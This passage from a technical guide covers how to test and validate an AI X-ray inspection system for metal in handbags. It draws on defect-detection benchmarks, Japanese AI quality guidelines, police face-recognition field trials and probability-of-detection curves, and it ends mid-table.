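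Public benchmarks suggest how much a better model can add. MVTec AD has 5,354 images of 15 kinds of product, and Heckler-Kram and colleagues call it nearly perfectly solved. Codesota's leaderboard page, *MVTec AD*, listed a top AUROC of 99.6% for sorting defective from good images in April 2026. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, even that model would find about 97% of defects at a 3% false-alarm rate, slightly short of the target for the example line.

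The products in MVTec AD are also neatly aligned against plain backgrounds. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds with random textures and left the products unchanged. Popular methods lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points, and some changed places in the ranking. As a remedy, the paper proposes having one model find the relevant part of the image before another looks for defects in it.

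By 2025 the leading methods were often less than one point apart on the old benchmarks, according to *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025), which introduced a harder one. The new benchmark has eight products and more than 8,000 images, and MVTec, the software company behind both, keeps the answers to part of the test secret. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of defective pixels that the AI marks with the share of marked pixels that really are defective. These are some of the results on the secret part:

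| Product | PatchCore, an older method | Best of four 2025 contest entries | Roming and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 11.5% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Rice | 3.8% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| Vial | 2.3% | 48.7% | 64.4% |
| Sheet metal | 1.8% | 71.0% | 55.7% |
| Wall plugs | 0.0% | 14.4% | 26.4% |
| Can | 0.3% | 18.1% | 11.6% |
| **Average of all eight, best single method** | 3.7% | 53.8% | 57.4% |

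The 57.4% is an F1 score for marking defect pixels, so it does not mean that the AI misses 43% of defective products. If a scratch covers 100 pixels and the AI marks 100 pixels, half of them correctly, F1 is 50%, but the AI has still found the scratch. The score also pools the pixels of the whole test set, so one large defect can outweigh many tiny ones. K needs to know which bags to open and would have little use for an exact outline of the metal.

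*SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods score below 30% on both rice and cans. Better models raised the score on rice above 70% within the year, but no method in the table reached 20% on cans. Roming and colleagues, who scored 0.00% on cans in the public part of the test, describe the defects there as barely visible to the human eye. A developer with a problem like the cans should probably spend the next month on lighting and cameras instead of models.

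The system with the best average can also be a poor choice for a particular product. The 2026 system leads overall but is 15 points behind an older entry on sheet metal. On wall plugs it scored 79% in the public part of the test and 26% in the secret part, a drop its developers attribute to subtler defects in the secret part. J should therefore trust test results from its own bags more than any leaderboard.

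The detection track of the *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026) had an even stranger split between screening, which presumably means telling defective items from good ones, and locating the defect. The winner of the 14 teams scored 0.992 for screening, 0.618 for locating and 0.806 overall. The team that was best at locating defects, with 0.772, had the worst screening score, 0.255, and came second to last.

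Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and take instructions in words, might save J some work. In a second track of the 2025 contest, such models had to find both visible damage and logical defects, such as two swapped components, after seeing only a handful of normal images. Heckler-Kram and colleagues report large gains over earlier baselines and credit much of the progress to big pretrained models. They also warn that methods need to become more efficient to meet factories' limits on time and computing power.

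Photographs of products are quite different from X-rays of handbags, so J can't infer much from these results about how a general model would do on L's bags. J can find out fairly easily by running one on the same bags as its own AI. The model should give each bag a score, because yes-or-no answers produce only a single pair of rates, which J can't adjust to K's 3%.

### Set the threshold last

Every change to the images, data or model shifts the scores. If J started by moving the threshold, which takes almost no effort, J would have to set it again after each change.

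J can tell whether the threshold is badly placed by listing the scores of the missed bags. If most of them are just below the threshold, and few clean bags score there, lowering it slightly will catch the missed bags with few extra false alarms. If the missed bags score well within the range of the clean bags, they are confident misses, and J has to go back to the earlier causes. In one image from Roming and colleagues, their system detected a scratch on sheet metal, but a poorly placed threshold erased part of it.

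Heckler-Kram and colleagues note that researchers have often ignored the choice of threshold, although every real line needs one. The original SuperAD system chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on the labelled test images. K could not do that, because the correct labels for future bags are unknown. Roming and colleagues instead set aside an eighth of the defect-free training images, found the value that 95% of the scores in those images fell below, and multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.5. This method needs no images of defects, but it also gives no detection rate, so J would still have to check the result on bags with metal.

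### Why 100% is out of reach

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes rules out 100% accuracy, meaning no misses and no false alarms, because training data are only samples of reality. This argument shows that nobody can guarantee 100% accuracy, but it doesn't rule out an AI achieving it. The X-ray image sets a firmer limit. If a bag with a shaving behind its buckle produces the same image as a clean bag, apart from random noise, no AI can reliably tell them apart, however much data it was trained on. A different machine might, but it would have its own limits.

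The council's examples show that an AI can be useful in a plant without being perfect if other safeguards provide the rest of the safety. If an AI proposes operating settings to raise output, ordinary software can keep them within a fixed range. If an AI predicts trouble in the next half hour or the next few days, an operator can check the warning before acting on it. The council also advises against writing "zero errors" as a target and suggests wording such as "minimize the rate of false negatives". That wording is more honest, but no one can test it until a number is added.

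Adding a second AI helps less than the miss rates suggest. Two AIs that each miss 2% of metal objects would both miss the same object one time in 2,500 if their errors were independent. But if both learned from the same images, they will probably miss the same hidden blade. The council counts a group of voting AIs as one AI and gives no credit for the redundancy. It gives credit for a separate system without AI if somebody has confirmed that system's reliability.

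None of this excuses a particular miss. That J cannot reach 100% is no evidence that 90% was the best it could do.

### What "feasible" can mean

In an earlier chapter of the guidance, METI asks whether the developer has improved accuracy and safety "to a reasonably feasible extent during development". METI also accepts that there are limits to how far detection can be developed, and that J built the AI for K's particular business. There are at least three ways to read this.

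One option is to require J to match the state of the art, which is demanding but hard to apply when the best system for rice is 15 points behind on sheet metal. The system by Roming and colleagues also uses a vision model with about 840 million adjustable values, which may be too slow or too expensive for a small firm's line. The state of the art on photographs may also have little to do with what is possible on X-rays.

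Designers can also compare the cost of an improvement with the harm it avoids. Suppose a second X-ray view costs ¥3 million a year. If it raised the detection rate on the example line from 90% to 98%, it would prevent four misses a year, at ¥750,000 per miss prevented. If J had already reached 98% by cheaper means and the second view raised it to 99%, it would prevent one miss every two years, at ¥6 million per miss prevented. The second view could therefore be clearly worth buying when the detection rate is 90%, but doubtful when it is already 98%.

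Even on this reading, a developer should not stop merely because the next improvement is expensive if the system's misses could kill someone. METI lets a firm weigh an AI's benefits against its risks when the AI is hard to compare with a human worker, but not where the AI might cause serious harm, such as damage to life or health. It would be odd to apply a looser rule to the AI's accuracy.

The third reading is that the contract sets the standard, so J owes the accuracy that K paid for. METI considers their agreement alongside the standard of a reasonable human inspector. That seems right, because V, who was cut by the blade, never agreed to the contract. If the contract alone decided the matter, J and K could make weak work acceptable by setting a low price.

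The three readings work better together. J can look to the state of the art for improvements to try and choose among them by comparing cost and harm, while the contract sets a minimum that J must meet.

### The record that answers the objection

An obvious complaint is that "feasible" lets a lazy developer off. J could train one model, get 90%, and declare that it had reached the limit. The complaint is fair as far as METI's wording goes, since the list doesn't ask J to prove that it tried anything else. J can answer it with a short record of what it tried, how much each change gained and why it stopped. For the example line, the record might look like this:

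| Change | Detection rate at 3% false alarms | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 90% | – | – |
| Examine the image in tiles instead of shrinking it | 94% | ¥400,000 for a faster computer | Kept |
| Recheck 500 training labels | 94% | 3 hours | Kept, though with no measurable gain |
| Plant 400 more objects, mostly behind components | 98% | 33 hours | Kept |
| Use a larger model | 98% | Twice the processing time | Dropped |
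| Add a second X-ray view | 99% in a trial | ¥3 million a year | Not adopted; would prevent about one miss every two years |

K may disagree with the last line, and the record lets it object before anyone is hurt. The failed attempts are also worth keeping, because a larger model that did not improve accuracy is evidence that the model was no longer the main problem.

The record should give counts as well as percentages, because small gains can easily be due to luck. Suppose J made these comparisons on 400 bags with metal, so that one percentage point is four bags. If the second view finds five bags that the single view missed, but misses one that the single view found, the net gain is four bags. Even if the two were equally good, a split at least that favorable would occur about 11% of the time, so J would need to test more bags before relying on the 99%.

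The Liaison Council already publishes a template that could hold such a record. Developers use it to note the main causes of poor quality, the steps they took and when. For each requirement, they must show that they met it or explain why it doesn't apply. The template would need extra columns for the gain from each step and the reason for stopping.

A developer could still fill in the table with weak options. K, or an engineer it trusts, should therefore check that the record covers the image, the labels, the examples, the model and the threshold, and that J tried at least one strong current model. The record should also include a date for reviewing the decision to stop. A developer who gave up on something like the rice images in early 2025, when mainstream methods scored below 30%, would have had a good reason to stop, but it would have held for only a few months.

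## Test close to real operating conditions

J measured the 98% detection rate and 3% false alarm rate on bags that J chose, packed and scanned. K will run the AI on whatever L sends, using a machine that K's staff clean and adjust, so the rates could be quite different. METI therefore asks J to test under conditions close to K's, and K to check again once the AI is in use.

### Why the figures change in use

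The model was trained on images of particular bags from a particular machine, so anything that changes the image can change the score. L may release a bag with a thicker buckle. The X-ray tube emits fewer rays as it ages, dust settles on the detector, and vibration slowly shifts it out of alignment. On a line with ordinary cameras, a new lamp or afternoon sun on the conveyor can change the lighting.

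A faster belt blurs the image more and leaves the computer less time for each bag. If the belt moves at 0.5 metres a second and the detector collects rays for 2 milliseconds, the bag travels 1 mm during the exposure, which is the size of the smallest fragment the AI has to find. A system that can't keep up with the belt has to skip something. Live face recognition software may likewise have to process fewer faces or video frames when many people are in view, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). A test that feeds in saved images with no time limit won't show whether a system can keep up.

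Even a small change can matter if the threshold stays the same. The improved AI in the earlier bell-curve example finds 98% of the metal with 3% false alarms. Suppose an ageing tube lowers every score by half a standard deviation. The AI still ranks the bags in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change. But at the old threshold it finds only 94% of the metal, and the example line misses three bags a year instead of one. False alarms also fall from 3% to 0.9%, so K's staff would open fewer clean bags and might well think the machine had improved.

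The mix of defects in use can also differ from the mix in the test. Suppose the AI finds 99.5% of metal lying in the open and 92% of metal behind a component. If a fifth of J's test objects are behind components, the overall detection rate is 98%. If half of the metal in L's bags is behind components, the rate falls to about 96%, so the miss rate roughly doubles with the same AI and machine.

AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) treats this as a conflict between two aims. A dataset should contain each situation about as often as it occurs in real life, but it also needs enough examples of rare, dangerous situations. In AIST's example, it snows in Tokyo one or two days a year, but the developer of a self-driving car for the city may need a much larger share of snow images. J can satisfy both aims by testing many hidden objects, reporting their detection rate separately,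 and calculating the overall rate for the mix K expects.

### How much lighting can matter

The difference between scores on an easy benchmark and a realistic one is a poor measure of how much changed conditions reduce accuracy. In *SPARC* (2026), Han, Chu and colleagues cite an AUROC of 99.1% for the PatchCore method on the standard MVTec AD images, but it scored 71.0% on photographs of aircraft engine blades where the background, lighting and viewpoint changed after training. They warn that such gaps also reflect different products, different defects and general difficulty. The same caution applies to *Kaputt* (2025), a dataset in which items and their poses vary widely. Methods that do well on MVTec AD score no more than 56.96% on *Kaputt*, where guessing would give 50%.

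It is better to photograph the same objects under two sets of conditions. MVTec did this for the secret part of MVTec AD 2, which contains the same scenes under regular and varied lighting. Roming and colleagues list the scores of several systems on both sets, again as F1 for marking defective pixels:

| System and product | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| **Roming and colleagues, average of eight** | 57.4% | 54.4% |
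| Rice | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Can | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| **EfficientAD, an older method, average of eight** | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| Walnuts | 34.6% | 13.3% |
| Rice | 15.0% | 0.5% |

The newer system's score fell only three points on average, but its score on cans, which was already low, fell almost to zero. The varied set includes some images under familiar lighting, so the drop under unfamiliar lighting alone is probably larger. Roming and colleagues had also prepared for the change in lighting by randomly brightening or darkening their training images by up to 20%.

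*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results by lighting condition for two versions of another model, using the public part of the same benchmark. One change of lighting lowered the whole-image AUROC by 5.1 points in one version and 1.7 in the other. A different change lowered it by less than a quarter of a point in both. Under the first change, the version that lost only 1.7 points on whole images lost more at locating defects, 9.3 points against 4.3. J would still prefer that version for screening bags. These figures come from one training run per version, so small differences could be chance.

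### Police cameras in the street

Some of the most careful field tests of image recognition concern police cameras. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from US laboratory tests that their face recognition software was good, but they wanted to know how it performed in operation (Science & Technology in Policing, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran the test.

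In July and August 2022, NPL sent volunteers through the crowds at five live police deployments in London and Cardiff. The volunteers' faces were not on the police watchlist, so they didn't disturb the operation. NPL saved the video and later replayed it against a watchlist that included them. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk to record who had passed the cameras and when.

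When the software searched about 178,000 images using still photographs, it ranked the right person first every time. On live video, Mansfield reports, it recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks, up from 72% for earlier versions in earlier trials. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 people not on the list.

Street conditions may not explain the whole 11-point gap. The photograph search returned the best match regardless of its score, while the live system also required a score above a threshold. The live system may have matched some of the missed volunteers correctly, but with scores below the threshold.

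The live rate ranged from 83% to 94% depending on the surroundings. It was 83% for people under 20 and 90% for everyone else. But the volunteers under 18 all came on the busiest day, when taller people sometimes hid shorter ones from the camera, so the test couldn't fully separate the effect of age from that of crowding. Similarly, if J scanned every new bag model on the day the belt ran fastest, it would be hard to separate the effect of the new models from that of belt speed.

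The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has since replayed the video through another company's software for *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). That system's recognition rate was also 89% overall, ranging from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. Replaying old footage is cheap, and the comparison is fair because both systems are tested on the same crowd. However, every filming day was bright and sunny, so neither result is much of a guide to performance on a wet evening in December. NPL had also asked the 401 volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, an instruction the public doesn't get.

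In a third test, National Physical Laboratory (2025) examined the software in the Police National Database, which searches still photographs. When there was a correct match to find, the software returned it in more than 99% of searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. That is a good result for photographs, but someone could easily quote it for live cameras, where a police force should expect something closer to 89%.

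### Accuracy and stability

METI asks J to verify both accuracy and stability without defining the difference. AIST does define it, using "correctness" for the first. A model is correct if it works as intended on the data the developer has collected. It is stable if it also behaves as expected on other inputs, such as an image taken through a dirty lens. (AIST has since produced a fourth edition, which appears in an appendix to Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026).)

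J can measure accuracy with the detection rate and the false alarm rate on bags the AI has not seen. To assess stability, J also needs to measure how often the AI gives the same verdict when the same bag goes through again, and how much the detection and false alarm rates change as conditions vary within the range K will allow.

J needs both kinds of measure, because an AI that passes every bag is perfectly stable.

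AIST requires more as the risk rises. At the lowest level, the developer records what it did to stop the model from memorizing its training data. The next level requires test results on slightly altered data, and the highest requires some formal guarantee for data outside the datasets. AIST describes the methods for such guarantees as recent research that developers might use in future, so the middle level is probably the realistic one for most inspection lines.

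### Write the operating conditions down as ranges

"Close to real operating conditions" means little until somebody has measured the conditions. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes has the same problem when it asks for an AI that works "under various plant conditions". J and K could start with a table like this one:

| Condition | Agreed range | Where the figure comes from |
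|---|---|---|
| Bag models | The 12 that L makes now | L's order list |
| Belt speed | 0.3 to 0.5 m/s | Belt sensor, over a month |
| X-ray output | 90% to 100% of a new tube's | Daily reading with an empty belt |
| Bag position | Flat, tilted or on edge | A sample of recorded images |
| Time since detector cleaning | Up to 7 days | Cleaning log |

K's staff should supply the figures from logs where they can, because the night shift may run the belt at a different speed from the one in the manual. AIST advises developers to exclude situations that can't occur, such as snow in summer, but to keep rare ones that matter, such as snow in a Tokyo spring.

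Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. AIST gives a simple example with 700 combinations and expects a real case to reach 10,000. A technique from ordinary software testing helps, which is to cover every pair of settings instead of every combination. Three kinds of bag, three speeds, three levels of X-ray output and three positions make 81 combinations, but these nine runs include every pair:

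| Run | Bag | Belt speed | X-ray output | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tote | 0.3 m/s | 100% | Flat |
| 2 | Tote | 0.4 m/s | 95% | Tilted |
| 3 | Tote | 0.5 m/s | 90% | On edge |
| 4 | Handbag | 0.3 m/s | 95% | On edge |
| 5 | Handbag | 0.4 m/s | 90% | Flat |
| 6 | Handbag | 0.5 m/s | 100% | Tilted |
| 7 | Rucksack | 0.3 m/s | 90% | Tilted |
| 8 | Rucksack | 0.4 m/s | 100% | On edge |
| 9 | Rucksack | 0.5 m/s | 95% | Flat |

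With 20 contaminated bags in each run, J needs 180 scans. The runs could still miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as when a rucksack is scanned on edge at full speed.

### Replay recorded images

The cheapest test uses images K already has. If K saves a month of raw X-ray images, J can run the AI on images of more than 8,000 real bags without disturbing the line. This gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate and soon shows whether some bag model or shift causes most of the false alarms. The test provides little information about misses, because only about four of those bags contain metal and possibly nobody knows which ones.

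J should replay the images on the computer that K will use. Developers often train a model on powerful machines, then compress it to run on a smaller one on the factory floor, where even simple arithmetic can give slightly different results. AIST asks developers to examine these differences in advance. It recommends testing software that reproduces the calculations used in operation or, if that is too difficult, testing the whole system. J can run the same 1,000 images on both computers and compare the scores. If they differ by more than rounding error, J should repeat the accuracy test on K's computer.

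### Alter the images on purpose

A month of images won't include every condition in the agreed ranges, but J can imitate some of the missing ones. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) describes experiments that change the brightness and contrast of product photographs, blur them, and add random noise. The tests use increasingly severe noise and eight random patterns, which helps show whether a result depends on one lucky pattern.

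In one version of the experiment, only the images of good products change, so any rise in errors must come from false alarms. J should also alter only the images of bags with metal, to see how many more the AI misses.

The result is most useful when stated as a limit on operating conditions. Suppose the AI finds 98% of the metal until the X-ray output drops to 93% of a new tube's, but only 95% when the output reaches 90%. K's agreed range goes down to 90%, so either K must replace tubes sooner or J must train the AI on dimmer images.

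Altered images can be easier than real ones. If a tube's output halves, a pixel that received 10,000 photons now receives 5,000, and the random noise rises from 1% of the signal to about 1.4%. Halving the pixel values in software darkens the image equally but leaves the noise at 1%. J would have to add the extra noise and should then compare a few altered images with real scans taken at low output.

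### Pass the same bag through again

J also needs to know whether the AI gives the same answer twice. Suppose J sends 20 bags with metal through K's machine ten times each:

| Bags | Times flagged, out of 10 | Pairs of passes that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Ten passes of a bag make 45 pairs. If the AI flags the bag eight times, both results are "flag" in 28 pairs and "pass" in one, so agreement is 29 out of 45, or 64%. Average agreement over the 20 bags is about 96%. The detection rate is 186 out of 200 passes, or 93%.

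The two bags that the AI flags only some of the time probably score close to the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold or a second scan might catch them. A second scan won't help with the bag that the AI never flags, so J should look at where the metal is in that bag.

J should record the scores as well as the verdicts. With a threshold of 0.50, a bag that scores between 0.52 and 0.90 gets ten correct flags, but the system could easily miss it once the tube ages.

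The test is worth doing twice, first with the bag fixed to a tray and then with a person picking it up and putting it down between passes. The first shows variation in the machine, and the second adds variation in the bag's position. With only 20 bags, this test can't replace the larger one for measuring the detection rate.

### Plant metal in the real flow

To measure misses on the working line, someone has to plant metal in bags from normal production. AIST likewise suggests reproducing rare cases during tests of the complete system if developers could not prepare them earlier. If K's staff plant metal in five of the about 400 bags K handles each day, they will have 150 results after 30 working days, enough for the 149-bag test that allows no misses. The bags should cover different models, lots and shifts.

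NPL's method with the volunteers works well here too. Each planted bag needs a barcode and a log entry so J can match the AI's result to the right bag. Someone other than J should choose the objects and hide them, because a developer may unconsciously put the metal where the AI will detect it. The people running the line shouldn't know which bags are planted, or they may handle them more carefully than usual.

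Planting metal creates the danger the inspection is meant to prevent, so K should use blunt, numbered pieces and hold back each day's bags until all five are back in the box.

Even a perfect test score doesn't guarantee that the system will detect real metal objects, because the planted ones may differ from them. For example, staff may drop a blade into the main compartment, while real blades slip into the lining. K can reduce this difference by planting objects that match the size, material and position of those its inspectors have found.

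### Run the AI silently beside the inspectors

In a silent run, the AI scores every bag while the existing inspection continues to decide which ones pass. K sees how the whole system runs at full speed, including crashes, queues and dirty detectors. In three months, the AI would process 25,000 bags and flag about 750 at a 3% false alarm rate. K would then know that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if bags in the same lot tend to be alike.

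K should open every bag that the AI flags, including those its inspectors have passed, because sending a flagged bag to a customer for the sake of the experiment would be hard to justify. Opening 750 bags takes about 25 hours.

A silent run provides much weaker evidence about misses. Suppose that over a year the inspectors find 40 pieces of metal and the AI finds 49, with 39 found by both. Together they found 50, so the AI seems to detect 98%. But if five more pieces lay behind components where neither noticed them, the true rate would be 89%, and the records would be the same. Opening passed bags at random would hardly help, since K would have to open 20,000 on average to find one of the five. Continuing to plant metal during the silent run is a much cheaper way to find such blind spots.

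### Accept the system on site

According to Zanon Diaz and colleagues, makers of high-risk medical devices usually accept an inspection system in three steps. They first check the installation, including the camera model, the software versions and the conversion from pixels to millimetres. They then confirm that the system gives valid results under the expected conditions. Finally, they test whether it is repeatable and consistent in normal production.

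K could follow the same steps with the bags, using its own staff on every shift and pass marks agreed with J beforehand. Finding a wrong driver version in the first step wastes far less work than finding it after running 150 planted bags.

AIST describes a more gradual approach in which the AI first works under human supervision, where the required quality is lower. It must then pass a second check before it runs unattended. Developers treat what they learn during the supervised period as trial results for unattended operation.

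Acceptance applies only to the version that K tested. In the medical-device industry, retraining a model means validating it again in full. That may be excessive for handbags, but J should at least repeat the replay and a smaller planted test after each update. Performance can also drift without a software change.

### When defects are few and the line can't stop

Factory managers may object that testing close to real operating conditions is impractical, because they see a real defect only once a week and an hour's stoppage costs more than the test is worth.

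The objection partly applies to the repeated passes and the nine runs, which need the machine to themselves. J and K can do these during maintenance, before the line opens, or on a second machine of the same type. The other tests don't stop the line. Replaying images takes no time on it, and during a silent run the line still uses the results of the existing inspection. NPL's test took place during real police operations.

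The tests also take a modest amount of staff time for a line that inspects toys or food. If K's inspectors spend 30 seconds on each bag, they work about 830 hours a year. An arrangement that halves this, like the one in METI's case, saves about 415 hours a year, so delaying it for ten weeks of tests forgoes about 80 hours of savings. Planting 150 bags at five minutes each adds another 12 or 13 hours. A small firm with one inspector may find even this difficult.

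Some defects, such as a crack deep inside a weld, are hard to plant. A longer silent run will collect more real ones, but slowly. If K's inspectors find 40 pieces of metal a year, they need almost four years to reach 149. In the meantime, J can cover normal conditions thoroughly. The Liaison Council takes this approach in its example of an AI that detects early signs of trouble in a plant. At the lowest level of strictness, the developer must sample normal operation exhaustively but need not cover data from abnormal operation.

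K can also limit the AI to what the tests have covered. For the first three months, the AI might decide alone on only the eight bag models in the planted test, at belt speeds up to 0.4 m/s, while inspectors still check everything else. When K sets a limit, it should also state the test result that would remove it, such as 149 planted bags without a miss at the higher speed. Otherwise a temporary limit tends to become permanent or be forgotten.

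New bag models will keep arriving, and K can't repeat a ten-week test for each. Han and colleagues offer a partial remedy that uses at most eight images of known good products from the new lot. Their method finds how these images differ, treats those differences as harmless, and removes them before the AI scores the rest. On MVTec AD 2, it raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6%. The gain was only about two points on the engine blades, and some detectors became slightly worse on benchmarks with no deliberate change in conditions. The method could also remove signs of a real defect that resembles normal variation. K would therefore still need to plant metal in some bags of the new model before letting the AI pass that model on its own.

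## Find the conditions in which detection is poor

The tests so far give J one detection rate, and that rate can look healthy while the AI fails badly in one kind of bag. METI asks developers to identify such conditions. Suppose J plants 50 metal objects and sorts the results by position:

| Position | Planted | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 46 | 46 | 100% |
| Behind a component | 4 | 3 | 75% |
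| **All objects** | 50 | 49 | 98% |

The 98% meets the target for the example line, but only because J hid so few objects. Four hidden objects are also too few to prove a weakness. The true detection rate for hidden objects could plausibly be from 19% to 99%, and even if position made no difference, there was an 8% chance that the single miss would be one of those four. If J hides another 40 objects and the AI finds 30 of them, the plausible range narrows to between 59% and 87%, and even 87% would be poor.

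An average like this one may have concealed the weakness that let the box-cutter blade through in METI's case.

### Plot detection against size

Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft and power stations plot a probability-of-detection curve, which shows the chance of finding a defect of each size. The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009) explains that the aim is to learn the largest crack the system can miss, rather than the smallest it can find.

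Early analysts divided the number of cracks found by the number present, which gave one detection rate for all sizes. Later analysts grouped the cracks by size, but narrow groups held too few cracks for a reliable estimate, and wide groups mixed easy cracks with hard ones. Analysts now assume that the probability of detection follows a smooth curve as crack size changes, and they fit that curve to all the results.

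Suppose J plants 120 steel fragments of six lengths, all in the open:

| Length | Planted | Found | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 20 | 4 | 18% |
| 1.0 mm | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 1.5 mm | 20 | 16 | 82% |
| 2.0 mm | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 2.5 mm | 20 | 20 | 99% |
| 3.0 mm | 20 | 20 | over 99% |

A common choice of curve, where P is the chance of detection, is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × length

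Software calculates the b₀ and b₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable. Here they are about −3 and 3 (with length in millimetres), so the AI finds half of the 1 mm fragments and 90% of those 1.7 mm long. A different set of 120 fragments would have given a slightly different curve, so engineers also calculate a longer length to allow for this variation. Here it is about 2.0 mm, and J can be 95% confident that the AI finds at least 90% of fragments that long.

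*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), which applied a neural network to ultrasonic scans, calls this 90/95 size the standard measure of performance. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) traces the choice of 90 and 95 to aircraft maintenance and reports that it was arbitrary from the start. L needs 98%, so J should instead read the curve at 98%, which gives a size of about 2.3 mm before any allowance for chance.

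The curve also shows that a figure like "98% of objects of 1 mm or larger" may depend heavily on the sizes of the test objects. If nine in ten were 3 mm long and the rest 1.5 mm, this AI would find 98% of them, even though it misses half of 1 mm fragments.

The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 defects for a curve based on hits and misses, and says 120 give a much more precise result. It also recommends three times as many places without defects as with them, to measure false alarms. Test designers tend to include too many large defects because small ones are hard to make. Defects that the system always finds add little to the curve, so J should concentrate on lengths where the detection rate is still rising. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), from the standards body ASTM, contains a procedure for the statistics.

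Forty defects may be enough if the system gives a signal that grows with defect size, since a signal carries more information than a yes or no. The method assumes that this signal follows a straight line with even scatter around it. An AI's score looks like a suitable signal, but neural network scores often bunch up near 0 and 1, which breaks that assumption. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) describes a simple way to avoid the problem, which is to apply a threshold to the score and record only hits and misses. J should use the same threshold that K will use.

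J also has to decide what counts as a hit. *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation* (2023) counts an X-ray image as a success only if the marked area matches the defect with an F1 score above 50%. K only needs the bag flagged, so a looser rule makes sense, but some hits will be due to chance. If the AI flags 3% of clean bags, it will also flag about 3% of bags with a speck of metal too small to detect, so the curve will start at about 3% instead of zero.

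### Size is not enough

On J's curve, a 2 cm blade has an almost 100% chance of detection. If K had used a curve based on length alone, K would therefore have expected the object that cut V to be detected.

Length is a poor measure of size for X-rays. The Department of Defense wants a measure on which similar defects produce similar signals. A box-cutter blade is about half a millimetre thick, so when it lies flat, the beam passes through less steel than it would in a 3 mm ball. When the blade stands on edge, the beam passes through much more steel, but the blade shows up only as a thin line. Thickness along the beam, together with the area of the shadow, would probably be a better measure.

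The rest of the trouble is that the curve averages over everything else. The X-ray scattering paper points out that its own curve mixes different objects, defect locations and shapes, and suggests a curve with several variables. J could add one for position:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × thickness + b₂ × hidden

Here "hidden" is 1 for an object behind a component and 0 otherwise. If b₁ is 3 per millimetre and b₂ is −3, hiding an object has the same effect as making it 1 mm thinner. J can add orientation and material in the same way, plus extra terms if, for example, hiding a flat blade lowers detection more than hiding a ball does. Each added term requires more test objects.

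Traditional inspectors save effort by testing mainly the worst cases. If ultrasound finds the crack that physics makes hardest to see, they can argue that it will find the easier ones. This argument is less safe with AI, according to *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) by ENIQ, a European network for inspection in nuclear plants. A model learns from examples, not from physics, so it can miss a flaw that a human inspector would recognise. ENIQ therefore suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases too. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) added the 2021 guidance to its table of recommended practices.

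J therefore needs two lists, one of objects that X-rays show poorly and one of objects that are rare in the AI's training data. A brass zip pull might show clearly on the screen but still be rare in that data, so it would belong only on the second list. ENIQ also recommends a blind trial, in which the developer knows nothing about the test data beforehand. It allows the trial to include flaws smaller than those the system has to find, which show how much margin the system has.

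False alarms on clean bags can hint at where detection is poor, and measuring them takes less work than planting metal. ENIQ expects an AI that meets unfamiliar data to raise more false alarms before anyone notices more misses, because clean items are much more common. If the AI raises false alarms on 12% of clean bags of one model and 3% of the others, J should plant metal in that model first. A low false alarm rate doesn't show that detection is good, though, because an AI that can't detect metal behind a buckle may still raise few false alarms on that bag.

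### Build a condition table

To go beyond one or two variables, J can list the factors that might matter and choose a few settings for each:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Object | Fragment, needle, blade |
| Angle to the beam | Flat, tilted, on edge |
| Position | Main compartment, seam, corner |
| Material in front | Cloth, plastic, metal |

K's inspectors should help write this table, because they know where they have found metal. Nine runs of 20 objects can cover every pair of settings, as in the test of operating conditions.

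Suppose J looks more closely at any run with two or more misses. If the AI finds only 75% of objects under one run's conditions, J will notice about 98% of the time. But an AI that finds 98% of objects under all conditions has about a 43% chance of producing at least one such run. J should therefore repeat the run with fresh objects before drawing any conclusion. If the misses recur, J can change one setting at a time to find out which one affects detection.

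The nine runs include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings, such as a flat blade behind metal. A plan with 27 runs includes all 108, but its 540 objects, at five minutes each, take 45 hours to test instead of 15. The extra time seems justified if a missed blade can injure someone.

J can collect more training images for a confirmed weakness, have a person inspect the affected bags, or tell K not to use the AI on them.

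### How AIST handled scarce defects

Many developers can't plant defects at will and have to fill the table from whatever images they own. AIST tried this on public data in *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision, Annex 2* (2021). One dataset had 1,344 photographs of magnetic tiles, which AIST sorted by defect and brightness:

| Type | All images | Bright | Medium | Dark |
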